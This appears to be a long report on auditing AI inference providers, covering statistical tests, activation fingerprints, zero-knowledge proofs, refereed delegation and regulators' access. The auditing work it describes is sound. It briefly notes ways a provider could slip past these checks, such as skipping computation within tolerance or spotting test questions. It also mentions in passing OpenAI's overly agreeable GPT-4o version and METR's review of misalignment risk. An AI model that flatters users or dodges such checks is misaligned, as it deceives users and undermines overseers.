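In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services, run by nine companies, that hosted four Llama models. They found that 11 of the services, including all four of Perplexity's, gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar. All of Together AI's services passed. Liang, a co-author, is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest.

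Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But the test doesn't show what caused a difference, which could be compression, a watermark, fine-tuning or a software fault. It is also a poor guide to quality, because the distance between two services was only moderately related to the gap in their scores on a programming test. The survey is now more than two years old, so it is better evidence that hosts can differ than of how any of these companies behaves today.

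Developers of open models have also checked the companies that host them. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published comparisons of the services offering its Kimi K2 model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that some of these services reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version, based on rough statistics about how the model used tools. Moonshot knows best how Kimi should behave, but it also sells access to Kimi and so competes with the companies it was checking.

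The model tested for a public ranking can also differ from the one released. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised the model's score on LMArena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score, which ranked second, belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made the difference clearer, and LMArena tightened its rules. The released version later ranked 32nd.

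The votes were genuine evidence about the experimental model, but not about the model that developers were downloading. Outsiders could show this because Meta had published the weights. With a closed model, they would have had nothing to compare with the ranked version.

### Honest variation and partial swaps

The 2024 test compares a service with one or two standard ways of running the model, but honest companies run the same model in many ways. They choose different temperatures (the setting that controls how random the answers are), discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own default system prompts, all of which affect the answers. A strict test will therefore wrongly flag honest companies, while a lenient one will miss real swaps, especially if a company replaces the model for only some requests.

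Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate honest variation from swaps. They run each answer through the claimed model's weights and measure how surprising the wording is relative to what that model would typically write. A different temperature makes the whole batch more or less surprising, so they find the temperature that best fits the batch and adjust for it. If a second model wrote some of the answers, a few should still look very unlikely, and the test counts these. To decide how many are too many, they generated honest answers under 16 to 19 settings and allowed for the setting that produced the most such answers.

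The team tried this on 26 services that each hosted one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any service. In calculating this rate, the team assumed that all 26 companies were honest, based mainly on the companies' documentation and a short check of their settings.

To simulate cheating, the team mixed in real answers from other models. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the swap in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings, and the median chance was 99%. In the main comparison using short answers, an adapted version of the 2024 test detected none of these partial swaps.

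The new test also misses some substitutions. It performed worst when the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. In one setting, it had at most a 7% chance of detecting the substitution when a quarter of the answers came from the older release. A change between releases could matter a great deal to an auditor whose findings apply only to one version.

When answers were short, the test also almost never flagged services that used heavily compressed weights. But it flagged one company, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. Such a flag would be useful to a customer who had paid for the unmodified model, but would mislead one who only wanted to know which weights were running.

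Another recent method is to ask the model for something with no right answer, such as a random number or coin flips. Models' answers to these requests aren't truly random, and each model has its own patterns. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, learn these patterns from a trusted service and from likely substitutes, and look for them in the suspect service's answers. When 30% of requests went to another model, they detected it 85% of the time on average, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. These figures cover only pairs of models that were different enough for the method to work. If they had already studied the substitute, they could also estimate its share of the traffic to within about four percentage points.

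When Zhang and colleagues compared companies hosting the same model, the method flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. They attribute this to real differences in compression and low-level software. If so, a sensitive enough test will find a difference between almost any two hosts, and the customer still has to decide which differences matter.

### One request in a hundred

With AFTune, the system of recorded calculations described earlier, a customer who checked 300 random requests would have about a 95% chance of catching a company that sent 1% of all requests to another model. That figure treats every check as perfect. Each check then has a 99% chance of landing on a request that the right model answered, so the chance of missing every swap is

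0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The same 300 checks are enough whether the service handles a million requests a day or a billion. But if the company diverts only one request in 1,000, the customer needs about 3,000 checks for the same confidence.

Tests based on answers alone are far from perfect at detecting swaps of individual requests. Depending on the model and settings, *API-TAIL* allows between five and eight unlikely answers in a batch of 200 before it flags a service, because services that haven't swapped the model produce some too. If the company swaps 1% of requests, a batch of 200 will contain two swapped answers on average, so the service would usually pass even if both stood out clearly. The lowest rate Mei and colleagues tried was 5%, where the chance of detection with 200 requests ranged from zero to 96%, depending on the substitute and the settings. AFTune comes much closer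 to a perfect check, but it needs the company's cooperation.

The calculation also depends on the customer's requests being a fair sample of everyone's, although they all come from one account. Cai and colleagues warn that a dishonest company might recognise test questions and treat them better.

### Stronger checks for a verifier who holds the weights

A verifier with a copy of the weights could rerun a request and check whether the answer is exactly the same. This check often fails even if the company is honest, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. A machine that kept only three significant figures would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but it would calculate 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010.

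When a GPU adds up numbers, the order slightly affects the result, and that order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and everything after that word may then change. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same request 1,000 times with the randomness turned off, produced 80 different answers. A verifier therefore needs a tolerance, as AFTune's enclaves do.

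One solution is to compare activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the company record the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, and pack them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The verifier then runs the finished text through its own copy of the weights and compares the activations. This is much faster than generating the text, because the verifier can process all the tokens together instead of one at a time.

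Ong and colleagues chose the largest activations because rounding affects them least. They then counted how many of the 128 had changed in rough size, meaning the power of two in which the computer stores them:

| What the company ran | Activations that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The right model, on various chips and software | 28 at most |
| The right model with hidden extra instructions | 67 at least |
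| A different model | 125 at least |

They set the limit at 38 and made no errors in these experiments. Even an instruction to always praise tacos was enough to exceed the limit. The margin was much smaller when they tried to tell 8-bit calculations from 16-bit ones. They expect slight fine-tuning to be hard to detect.

The fingerprint is also limited in principle, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, because it shows that the text and the activations are consistent with each other but not that the model chose the words. Their own main method, Token-DiFR, checks whether it did. The company's software typically picks each token by adding random numbers to the model's scores and taking the highest total. It generates those numbers from a starting value, the seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the selection.

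In these tests, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly. When one didn't, the verifier measured how far the company's token fell short of the expected one, and averaged the results over many tokens. Rounding mostly causes small shortfalls, while a different or compressed model causes larger ones. The method could distinguish a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory of the conversation typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

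The hardest decision was what to count as honest. For one Qwen model, a second widely used software package produced differences about as large as those from compressing the working memory, even though it used the right weights and settings. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main definition of honest behaviour because including it would have meant tolerating the compression too. They note that users have to decide which differences are acceptable.

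In November 2025 they used the method on five companies hosting Llama 3.1 8B. They turned off the randomness, so they did not need a seed. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference and Silicon Flow's were close to an 8-bit version, as each company had advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. But Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference, so it would have been unfair to accuse them based on the scores alone.

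These checks can also reveal honest mistakes that a hash of the weights would miss. Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a fault in its serving software had gone undetected for weeks. The fault stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a survey of security research published in November, include a tolerance in their definition of "service integrity". For every request x, they require

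D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

where S(x) is the range of answers the service might give, with their probabilities, M*(x) is the same for the model the customer was promised, D is an agreed measure of distance, and ε is the largest difference the contract allows. The bill must also match the number of tokens the service actually used. The definition is useful because it makes the customer and the company settle D and ε before anyone runs a test.

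The survey covers 120 studies, including 50 defences. Of those meant to protect service integrity, customers could use only model equality testing without the company's help. The survey's search ended in June 2026, too early to include the random-number test or API-TAIL. Customers now have more tests to choose from, but these two still depend on a trusted service or the model's weights. Model equality testing can't verify the bill, which may include thousands of hidden reasoning tokens.

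### Closed models

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that customers of a closed model lack the weights, the full prompt and the seed, so they can't use activation fingerprints or repeat the random draw. They may still be able to compare a reseller's model with the owner's official service, because many buy access through resellers.

*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where different models tend to give different answers. In trials on 16 commercial services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and wrongly rejected none of the 16 honest controls.

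Such checks have found apparent fraud. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes a reseller that charged the official GPT-5 price for answers that matched those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. About 46% of the services in the study failed a check of the model's identity. Matching answers to a known model is strong evidence when the two models differ this much in size and price, but it isn't proof, because researchers have shown that a company can train one model to imitate another's fingerprint.

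A match with the official service shows only that the reseller is passing requests on faithfully. If OpenAI replaced the model behind its own service, the reseller's answers would change too, and the two would still match.

An outsider can test the official service itself by comparing today's answers with earlier ones, and this has become cheap enough to do regularly. Some companies report the probability the model assigned to each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that averages these figures over repeated requests for a single token. It could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

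Many services don't report these probabilities. To test such services, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two or more next tokens are tied as the most likely (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). A small change in the model can then break the tie and change how often each token appears. They found such prompts for most of the services they tested, and their method costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones.

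A customer who detects a change doesn't know what caused it. The owner may have replaced the weights, edited the system prompt or moved the service to different chips. The customer can ask for an explanation or repeat its own safety tests, but the answers alone won't establish the cause.

To show that a service is running the audited model, an outsider needs reference answers known to come from that model. Consistent answers from the service over time aren't enough, because the company could have replaced the model before the outsider collected the first ones. Every later comparison would then be with the replacement, and the service would pass each time. A deposited copy of the weights could supply the reference answers, but the owner of a closed model would have to agree to the deposit.

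## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof could show that a closed model's answers came from the audited version, even if customers have no reference answers from that version. The owner publishes a commitment to its weights once, then attaches a proof to an answer showing that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof, and it doesn't reveal the weights. Unlike hardware attestation, the method doesn't depend on a chip maker, and physical control of the machines doesn't help a company fake a proof. The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs, which several recent designs reduce by proving something weaker.

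### From commitment to check

Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, describes a system for transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. The process has four steps:

1. The owner hashes its weights in pieces and combines the hashes until a single value is left. It publishes that value, c_W, as its commitment.
2. When a request x arrives, the company runs the model, returns the answer y, and keeps the numbers that each layer passed to the next.
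3. For each layer, the company produces a proof that the output follows from the input and from the weights behind c_W. Each proof includes commitments to that input and output, so the company can't swap the numbers between layers.
4. The customer compares c_W with the value the owner announced, checks every layer's proof and the links between them, and confirms that the last link matches y.

Write f_W(x) for the answer that weights W give to the request x, and π for the complete proof. The check V(c_W, x, y, π) either accepts or rejects. Cryptographers ask for three properties:

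- Completeness: if y = f_W(x) and the company follows the procedure, the check accepts.
- Soundness: if y ≠ f_W(x), the company has almost no chance of producing a π that the check accepts. Wang puts that chance at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a 32-layer model, under standard cryptographic assumptions.
- Zero knowledge: π reveals nothing about W beyond what c_W, x and y already do. Formally, a program without the weights could produce proofs that look the same, if it could choose the checker's random challenges in advance. A real company can't choose them.

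The secrecy protects the owner from the checker. The company still sees the request, because it has to run the model on it.

A proof would be of little use if checking it took as much work as running the model. Many proof systems avoid this with random tests. Suppose a layer multiplies a table of weights W by a table of inputs X, and the company claims that the result is Y:

| | W | X | Y (claimed) |
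|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 3 | 5, 1 | 16, 20 |
| Second row | 1, 4 | 2, 6 | 13, 26 |

The last entry of Y should be 25. The checker can detect the error without redoing the multiplication by picking two random numbers, say 7 and 3, and using them to combine the columns. Combining the columns of X gives 38 and 32, and multiplying those by W gives 172 and 166. Combining the columns of Y gives 172 and 169, so Y must be wrong. If the arithmetic wraps round at 101, as in the earlier example of a shared key, the check misses this error only when the second random number is 0, a 1 in 101 chance. Real systems wrap round at enormous numbers, which makes the chance negligible.

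For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes about 69 billion small multiplications, and the random test takes about 50 million. A zero-knowledge proof applies such tests to committed numbers, so the checker never sees W. For steps other than multiplication and addition, Wang uses lookup tables of 65,536 precomputed values, and the company proves that each result appears in the right table.

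Making the proof is much harder than checking it, because the company has to express every step of the model in the proof system's arithmetic. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead at a thousand times the original computation or more.

### Full proofs, from zkLLM to NanoZK

In 2024, the ZKML system took about an hour on 128 virtual processors to prove one run of a small version of GPT-2. Later that year, Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang published zkLLM, which proved a run of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 in 803 seconds on one data-centre GPU, according to Song. When Anchuri and colleagues ran zkLLM on a consumer GPU with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. The proof's published size is 183 kB.

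Small models also became much faster to prove. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, report proving GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds.

NanoZK proves each layer separately, so several machines can share the work and none has to hold the whole computation in memory. The proof for each layer is under 7 kB, however wide the layer is. Proving a layer 128 numbers wide took 94 seconds on a CPU. Checking only the layer's attention part, which relates each token to the others, took 1.7 seconds.

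The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, each 768 numbers wide. Wang projects that proving all 12 layers would take about 14 minutes on one GPU or two minutes on 12 GPUs, with a total proof of about 83 kB. But the test machine ran out of memory on a complete layer only 256 numbers wide, and Llama-2-7B's layers are 4,096 wide. NanoZK is therefore stronger evidence for small proofs than for fast proving.

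Wang also proposes that auditors with limited time check only the layers that affect the output most. For GPT-2, choosing half the layers this way covered 64.7% of the model's measured sensitivity, compared with 54.3% for a random half. A company that knew which layers the auditor skipped could cheat in those layers, so full soundness still requires checking every layer.

Systems can now prove runs of much larger models. Song reports that FlashProve, another system from 2026, can do so for a 400-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Proving takes about 72 times as long as the same GPUs would take to process the text as input. Models process input much faster than they generate output, so the overhead may be smaller relative to the time needed to generate an answer. Even so, few companies would multiply their computing bill for every answer.

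### Checking one random path

Anchuri and colleagues cut the cost by checking only a small random part of the computation. In their description of a network, each neuron j has the value

a_j = φ(Σ w_ij a_i)

where the sum covers every neuron i that feeds into j, w_ij is the weight on the connection between them, and φ is a fixed function. The company commits to its weights in advance, and to all the neurons' values after each answer. The auditor then picks a random neuron in the last layer. The company reveals that neuron's value, the values that feed into it and the weights on those connections, and the auditor repeats the calculation. The auditor moves to one of the neurons that feed into the first, chosen at random, and continues back to the input.

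The team had first considered checking single neurons scattered through the network. That test was too weak because related models behave almost identically in their early layers, so most of the checks would pass. A path always includes late layers, and it ends at the request, which the company can't change.

With Llama-2-7B, the company's commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the auditor's check took 12.4 milliseconds. Making a zkLLM proof on the same computer took 388 seconds. The new proof was about 3.4 MB, nearly 20 times as large as the zkLLM proof.

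The two systems don't offer the same guarantees, though. The path check is not zero-knowledge, so every proof reveals some of the weights, and a long series of audits would disclose more and more of a model its owner wants to keep secret. Anchuri and colleagues suggest wrapping the path check in a zero-knowledge proof, which should still take less computation than proving the whole run, but they have not built this.

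The path check also has weaker soundness. The formal guarantee covers a company that runs a different model, with clearly different outputs, and honestly records what that model did. It assumes that such models also differ internally in ways that checking a random path will detect. The team tested this assumption by comparing the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base model it came from. On 25 short texts, the base model's recorded values did not fit the chat model's weights at any depth, and the average mismatch grew from about 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last. The team also tried to forge a convincing record and failed.

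A company that altered a single neuron would be much harder to catch. If the layer has N neurons, one random path has at most a 1 in N chance of reaching the altered one. With 4,096 neurons, an auditor would need more than 12,000 queries for a 95% chance of catching a company that altered one neuron in every answer. The method suits an auditor who wants to deter routine substitution and can send many queries, but not one who is worried about a few tampered answers.

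### Whole numbers and rounded numbers

Most published proofs have another weakness, which Song considers more fundamental than cost: they cover a different version of the model from the one that answers customers. Proof systems calculate exactly, with whole numbers, but AI services use rounded numbers because GPUs handle them faster. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a number has only about eight binary digits of precision, so 256 + 1 is stored as 256. Researchers therefore translate the model into whole numbers and prove that version's calculations.

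The whole-number stand-in can differ noticeably from the ordinary model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a few randomly chosen blocks of a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. It compared its stand-in with an ordinary version of the model at 334,705 positions in text, and the two agreed on the most likely next token about 85% of the time. If the disagreements were independent, a ten-token answer would match only about one time in five. The gap depends on how carefully the researchers translate the model. Wang measured almost no loss of predictive accuracy from NanoZK's tables, although that is an average and individual words could still differ.

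An honest company may therefore be unable to prove an answer it really gave, because the whole-number version would have chosen a different word. The failure can also leak information, since it depends on numbers inside the model that the proof is supposed to hide. Song calculates that if one honest answer in a million failed this way, someone who sent about a million requests would have a real chance of learning something secret.

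A company could avoid the mismatch by serving the whole-number version to its customers, but the customers would get a slightly different model from the one the developer trained and tested. The start-up Attestable announced something close to this in August 2026. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, reports that Attestable uses whole numbers for the model's large multiplications and rounded numbers for the other steps. Attestable gave results for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, on a single GPU. The proofs were 4 to 8 MiB and took less than a second to check. When noze wrote the post, Attestable had not named its proof system or published the proving time, and outsiders could not repeat the test, so the figures are hard to assess.

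### FlashProve-Next's tolerance for rounding

Song's FlashProve-Next, published in November 2026, keeps the service's arithmetic unchanged and proves that the rounding stayed within bounds. Software records the inputs and outputs of each large operation while the model runs. The company then commits to the record, and the proof recalculates a random sample of the operations. Each recorded output must be close enough to the recalculated one. The recalculations use the recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer.

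FlashProve-Next calculates a separate error limit for each operation, based on the size of its inputs and a published "contract" describing how the hardware and software round. A fixed percentage of the answer would not work as the limit. For example, a machine that stores every result in bfloat16 calculates (256 + 1) − 256 as 0 instead of 1. That error is 100% of the correct answer but only about 0.2% of the inputs' combined size.

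The limits seem well chosen. In tests on several open models, Song found no false rejections in more than two million blocks of honest computation. When a simulated cheat used compressed weights, every compressed operation fell outside the limits. But the contract requires the company to choose its settings carefully. A default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI software package, exceeded the limits by up to 39 times on one model. Correcting the settings slowed a test service by 1% to 3%.

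Any tolerance also leaves room for cheating. When a model processes a long document, it gives almost no weight to most of the earlier words at each step, and skipping them changes the result by less than rounding does. Song estimates that with documents of about 32,000 tokens, a company that knew exactly which words to skip could avoid about a third of the computation without being detected.

Recording the operations also takes time. The first version cut the test service's output by more than half. A later version slowed a 4-billion-parameter model by 1% to 13%, depending on the number of users and the length of the text.

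### How much cheating the sample can miss

FlashProve-Next's guarantee depends on how many operations it samples. If half of the computation, measured by the compute it takes, is wrong, a randomly chosen piece has a 50% chance of being correct. The chance that 105 random pieces are all correct is therefore 2⁻¹⁰⁵.

In the basic version, the random choice comes from hashing the company's own commitment, which means nobody else has to take part. But a dishonest company could change its record slightly and try again until it got a convenient sample. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service, so the overall chance of cheating successfully is at most

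2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹

or about one in two trillion. The system takes 105 samples from each of three pools (reading the input, generating text and choosing words), which makes 315. In a faster version, an outsider supplies the randomness after the company has committed to its record. This makes retrying much harder, so 153 samples are enough for a one-in-a-million limit.

These tiny probabilities apply only if at least half of a pool is wrong. A company could skip just under half of the computation on every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, so each proof would take about 6.6 times as much work.

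Song chose the threshold with cost-cutting companies in mind. Sending a whole request to a cheaper model makes nearly every operation wrong. A company that replaced only scattered pieces could stay below the threshold, but it would have to keep both models loaded and could save at most half of the computing cost. The default threshold is much less reassuring for a regulator concerned about content, because it also allows a company to substitute almost half of the words in an answer, and changing even one can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

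The main results for the four systems are:

| System | Model proved | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-7B | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Proves a whole-number version |
| NanoZK | One layer, 128 wide | 94 s | Under 7 kB | 1.7 s (attention part) | Approximates some functions with tables |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | About 6 ms | 3.4 MB | 12 ms | Reveals some weights; can miss small changes |
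| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 s | 8.4 MB | 10.8 s | Can miss errors in up to half of the computation |

The teams used different hardware, so only the rows for zkLLM and the path check can be compared almost directly. FlashProve-Next's figures are for the faster version, on a model with about 600 million parameters. Including preparation, each proof took 570 seconds, roughly 100 times as long as the 5.5 or so seconds the model took to produce the answer. The company also has to prove once that its commitment is well formed, which took about an hour.

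The only full proof Song has published for a 4-billion-parameter model uses six samples instead of 153. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the published proof covers selected multiplications and isn't linked to the answer a customer received.

Song used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify much of the soundness argument. The verified argument doesn't yet cover all of the code, and Song has not finished proving that the faster version reveals no secret data.

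### Two servers and a referee

Refereed delegation avoids proofs that require a lot of computation by having two servers run the same model on the same request. If their answers differ, a referee with very little computing power can find out which one is wrong, as long as at least one server is honest.

Suppose the calculation has 16 steps, and the servers agree on the input but not on the result of step 16. The referee asks both for their result at step 8, and they agree. The first disagreement must come later, so the referee asks about step 12, where they differ. They agree at step 10 and differ at step 11. The referee now knows that both servers had the same numbers after step 10, and needs to calculate only step 11 to see which server is wrong. This took four questions, and each further question doubles the number of steps the referee can handle. A calculation with a billion steps would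 need about 30 questions.

In the version by Anchuri and colleagues, each step is the value of one neuron. The servers also give a hash of all the earlier values, so if their hashes match at one step, they must agree on everything before it. For the final step, the servers reveal the inputs and weights for a single neuron, and the referee checks the weights against the owner's published commitment. The paper proves that the referee always accepts the correct claim if one server is honest.

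The model has to run twice, but that takes far less computation than multiplying the work by 100. Rounding differences between chips are a problem here too. Song reports that Verde, a system of this kind, solves this by fixing the order of the calculations, which slows a single GPU by 58% to 98%.

Finding a second server is harder with a closed model, because that server needs a full copy of the weights and an operator willing to contradict the first. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models separately from OpenAI, so more than one company has copies of some closed models. But those companies are business partners, and if both servers return the same wrong answer, the referee has no dispute to settle.

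### Which weights and which answers

All of these methods check an answer against a commitment, so someone has to establish that the commitment matches the audited model. Anchuri and colleagues assume that somebody computed the commitment correctly at the end of training, and NanoZK's checker compares the commitment with whatever the owner announced. An owner could have model A audited, commit to model B, and produce valid proofs about B.

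An auditor with access to the weights could close this gap by computing the commitment from the same file it tests. The owner would have to supply any random values it mixed into the commitment to hide the weights. For auditors without that access, *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the owner run a published test and prove that the model produced the answers. If these proofs and the proofs for customers' answers refer to the same commitment, a customer can tell that the tested model produced their answers. However, the owner has to see the questions to run the test, so this approach can't keep the test secret the way the enclave trials tried to.

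A commitment does not show that the model is as capable as the owner says. Song describes work from 2026 showing that an owner can choose hidden weights that make most of a seemingly large model do almost nothing. The proofs would still be valid because the answers would come from the committed weights.

Each proof also covers only one answer. If every answer came with a proof, and customers' software rejected any answer without one, the company could not send some customers to another model. Statistical tests and occasional inspections don't provide that coverage. But a proof takes 100 times the original computation, so Song expects companies to commit to every answer and prove about 1% of them, which would still roughly double the computing bill.

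If an outsider picks that 1% at random after the company has committed to its answers, the sample should expose routine substitution at a busy service, as in the AFTune calculation. But a company that swaps only one answer, perhaps for a particular customer, has a 99% chance of going undetected.

Even a proof for every answer would not show that the answers were true or safe. Inspecting the model's weights cannot always rule out hidden behaviour either, as theorists have proved under standard cryptographic assumptions.

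FlashProve-Next covers more of the serving stack than a hash of the weights does. Its commitment includes the hidden system prompt, the numerical format and the rule for choosing words, so a company can't quietly change the prompt and keep producing valid proofs. The first version leaves out separate filter models, which would need their own commitments and proofs.

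## What auditors and regulators can check at AI companies today

Few companies will pay for a proof with every answer, so outsiders mostly learn what happens inside an AI company when the law requires it to show them or when it invites them in. The European Commission has had the power to require this since 2 August 2026, and three American states have passed laws on disclosure or audits. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has worked by invitation with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

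### The European Commission's powers

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission supervises companies that supply general-purpose models. It normally starts by using its power under Article 91 to demand documents and other information. If these are not enough to judge whether a company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is the interface through which customers' programs send requests.) The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

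A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 the Commission can also require a company to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". This power is broader than the one the US government would have had under TikTok's draft agreement, which would have let it stop the service only for a short list of violations.

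The Act gives the Commission authority, but does not itself ensure that the model its experts examine is the one the public uses. An API set up for the evaluation could serve a different configuration from the one customers use. The experts could avoid this by also sending requests from ordinary accounts, but would then face the usual difficulties of testing from outside. Source code reveals little about a model's behaviour, and Article 92 does not mention weights. "Further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to cover a hash of the weights on a working machine, but the Commission would have to ask for it.

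The Act's strictest duties also depend on how a company trained its model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies ways to govern models while they answer requests, points out that the Act presumes a systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that this threshold ignores computation used afterwards. An operator can make a model more capable by letting it reason for longer or by having it produce many answers and picking the best. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training calculations might need only 10²⁴ with enough of this extra computation. Raising the limit on reasoning would not change the weights, so their hash would stay the same.

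### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. A large frontier developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

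The California law also requires companies to publish a report for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". This is the closest the law comes to addressing model substitution. A company that replaced its model with a substantially different one would have to publish a new report, but the company itself first judges what is substantial. A new system prompt or a compressed copy might not qualify, even if it changed which requests the model refused.

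Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include unauthorised changes to weights that lead to death or injury, but not a company's own decision to serve a different model. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that lied about which model it had assessed could break that rule, but the state could penalise it only if someone discovered the lie.

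New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, 2026). Faster reporting helps regulators respond to harm, but it doesn't routinely show them what a company is running.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Even a thorough annual audit could easily miss a change that is made and reversed between audits. OpenAI's unusually agreeable version of GPT-4o, for example, lasted four days in April 2025. An auditor could still find such a change afterwards if the company had kept reliable records of every configuration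 it served.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviewed two parts of the August 2026 report and separately assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published all three pieces within 16 days, but had very different access for the first than for the other two.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing,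 headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk that models act against their developer's intentions | Pace of Anthropic's AI research |
| Evidence | Internal risk report | Internal data and interviews over 11 weeks |
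| Anthropic's rights over publication | Could veto the review or redact any of it | Could redact non-public information |
| Redactions | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They still called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Reviewers can evidently criticise a company that has a veto over their work. But Jurkovic and colleagues relied on a document that Anthropic had written, so they could test its reasoning much better than its facts.

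In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark evidence was Anthropic's own index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

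*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, explains that METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It could look for inconsistencies in the scores and question the staff who understood them, but it could not rerun the tests.

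The access was still valuable because it let METR find differences between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which a hash or a cryptographic proof could not have revealed. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

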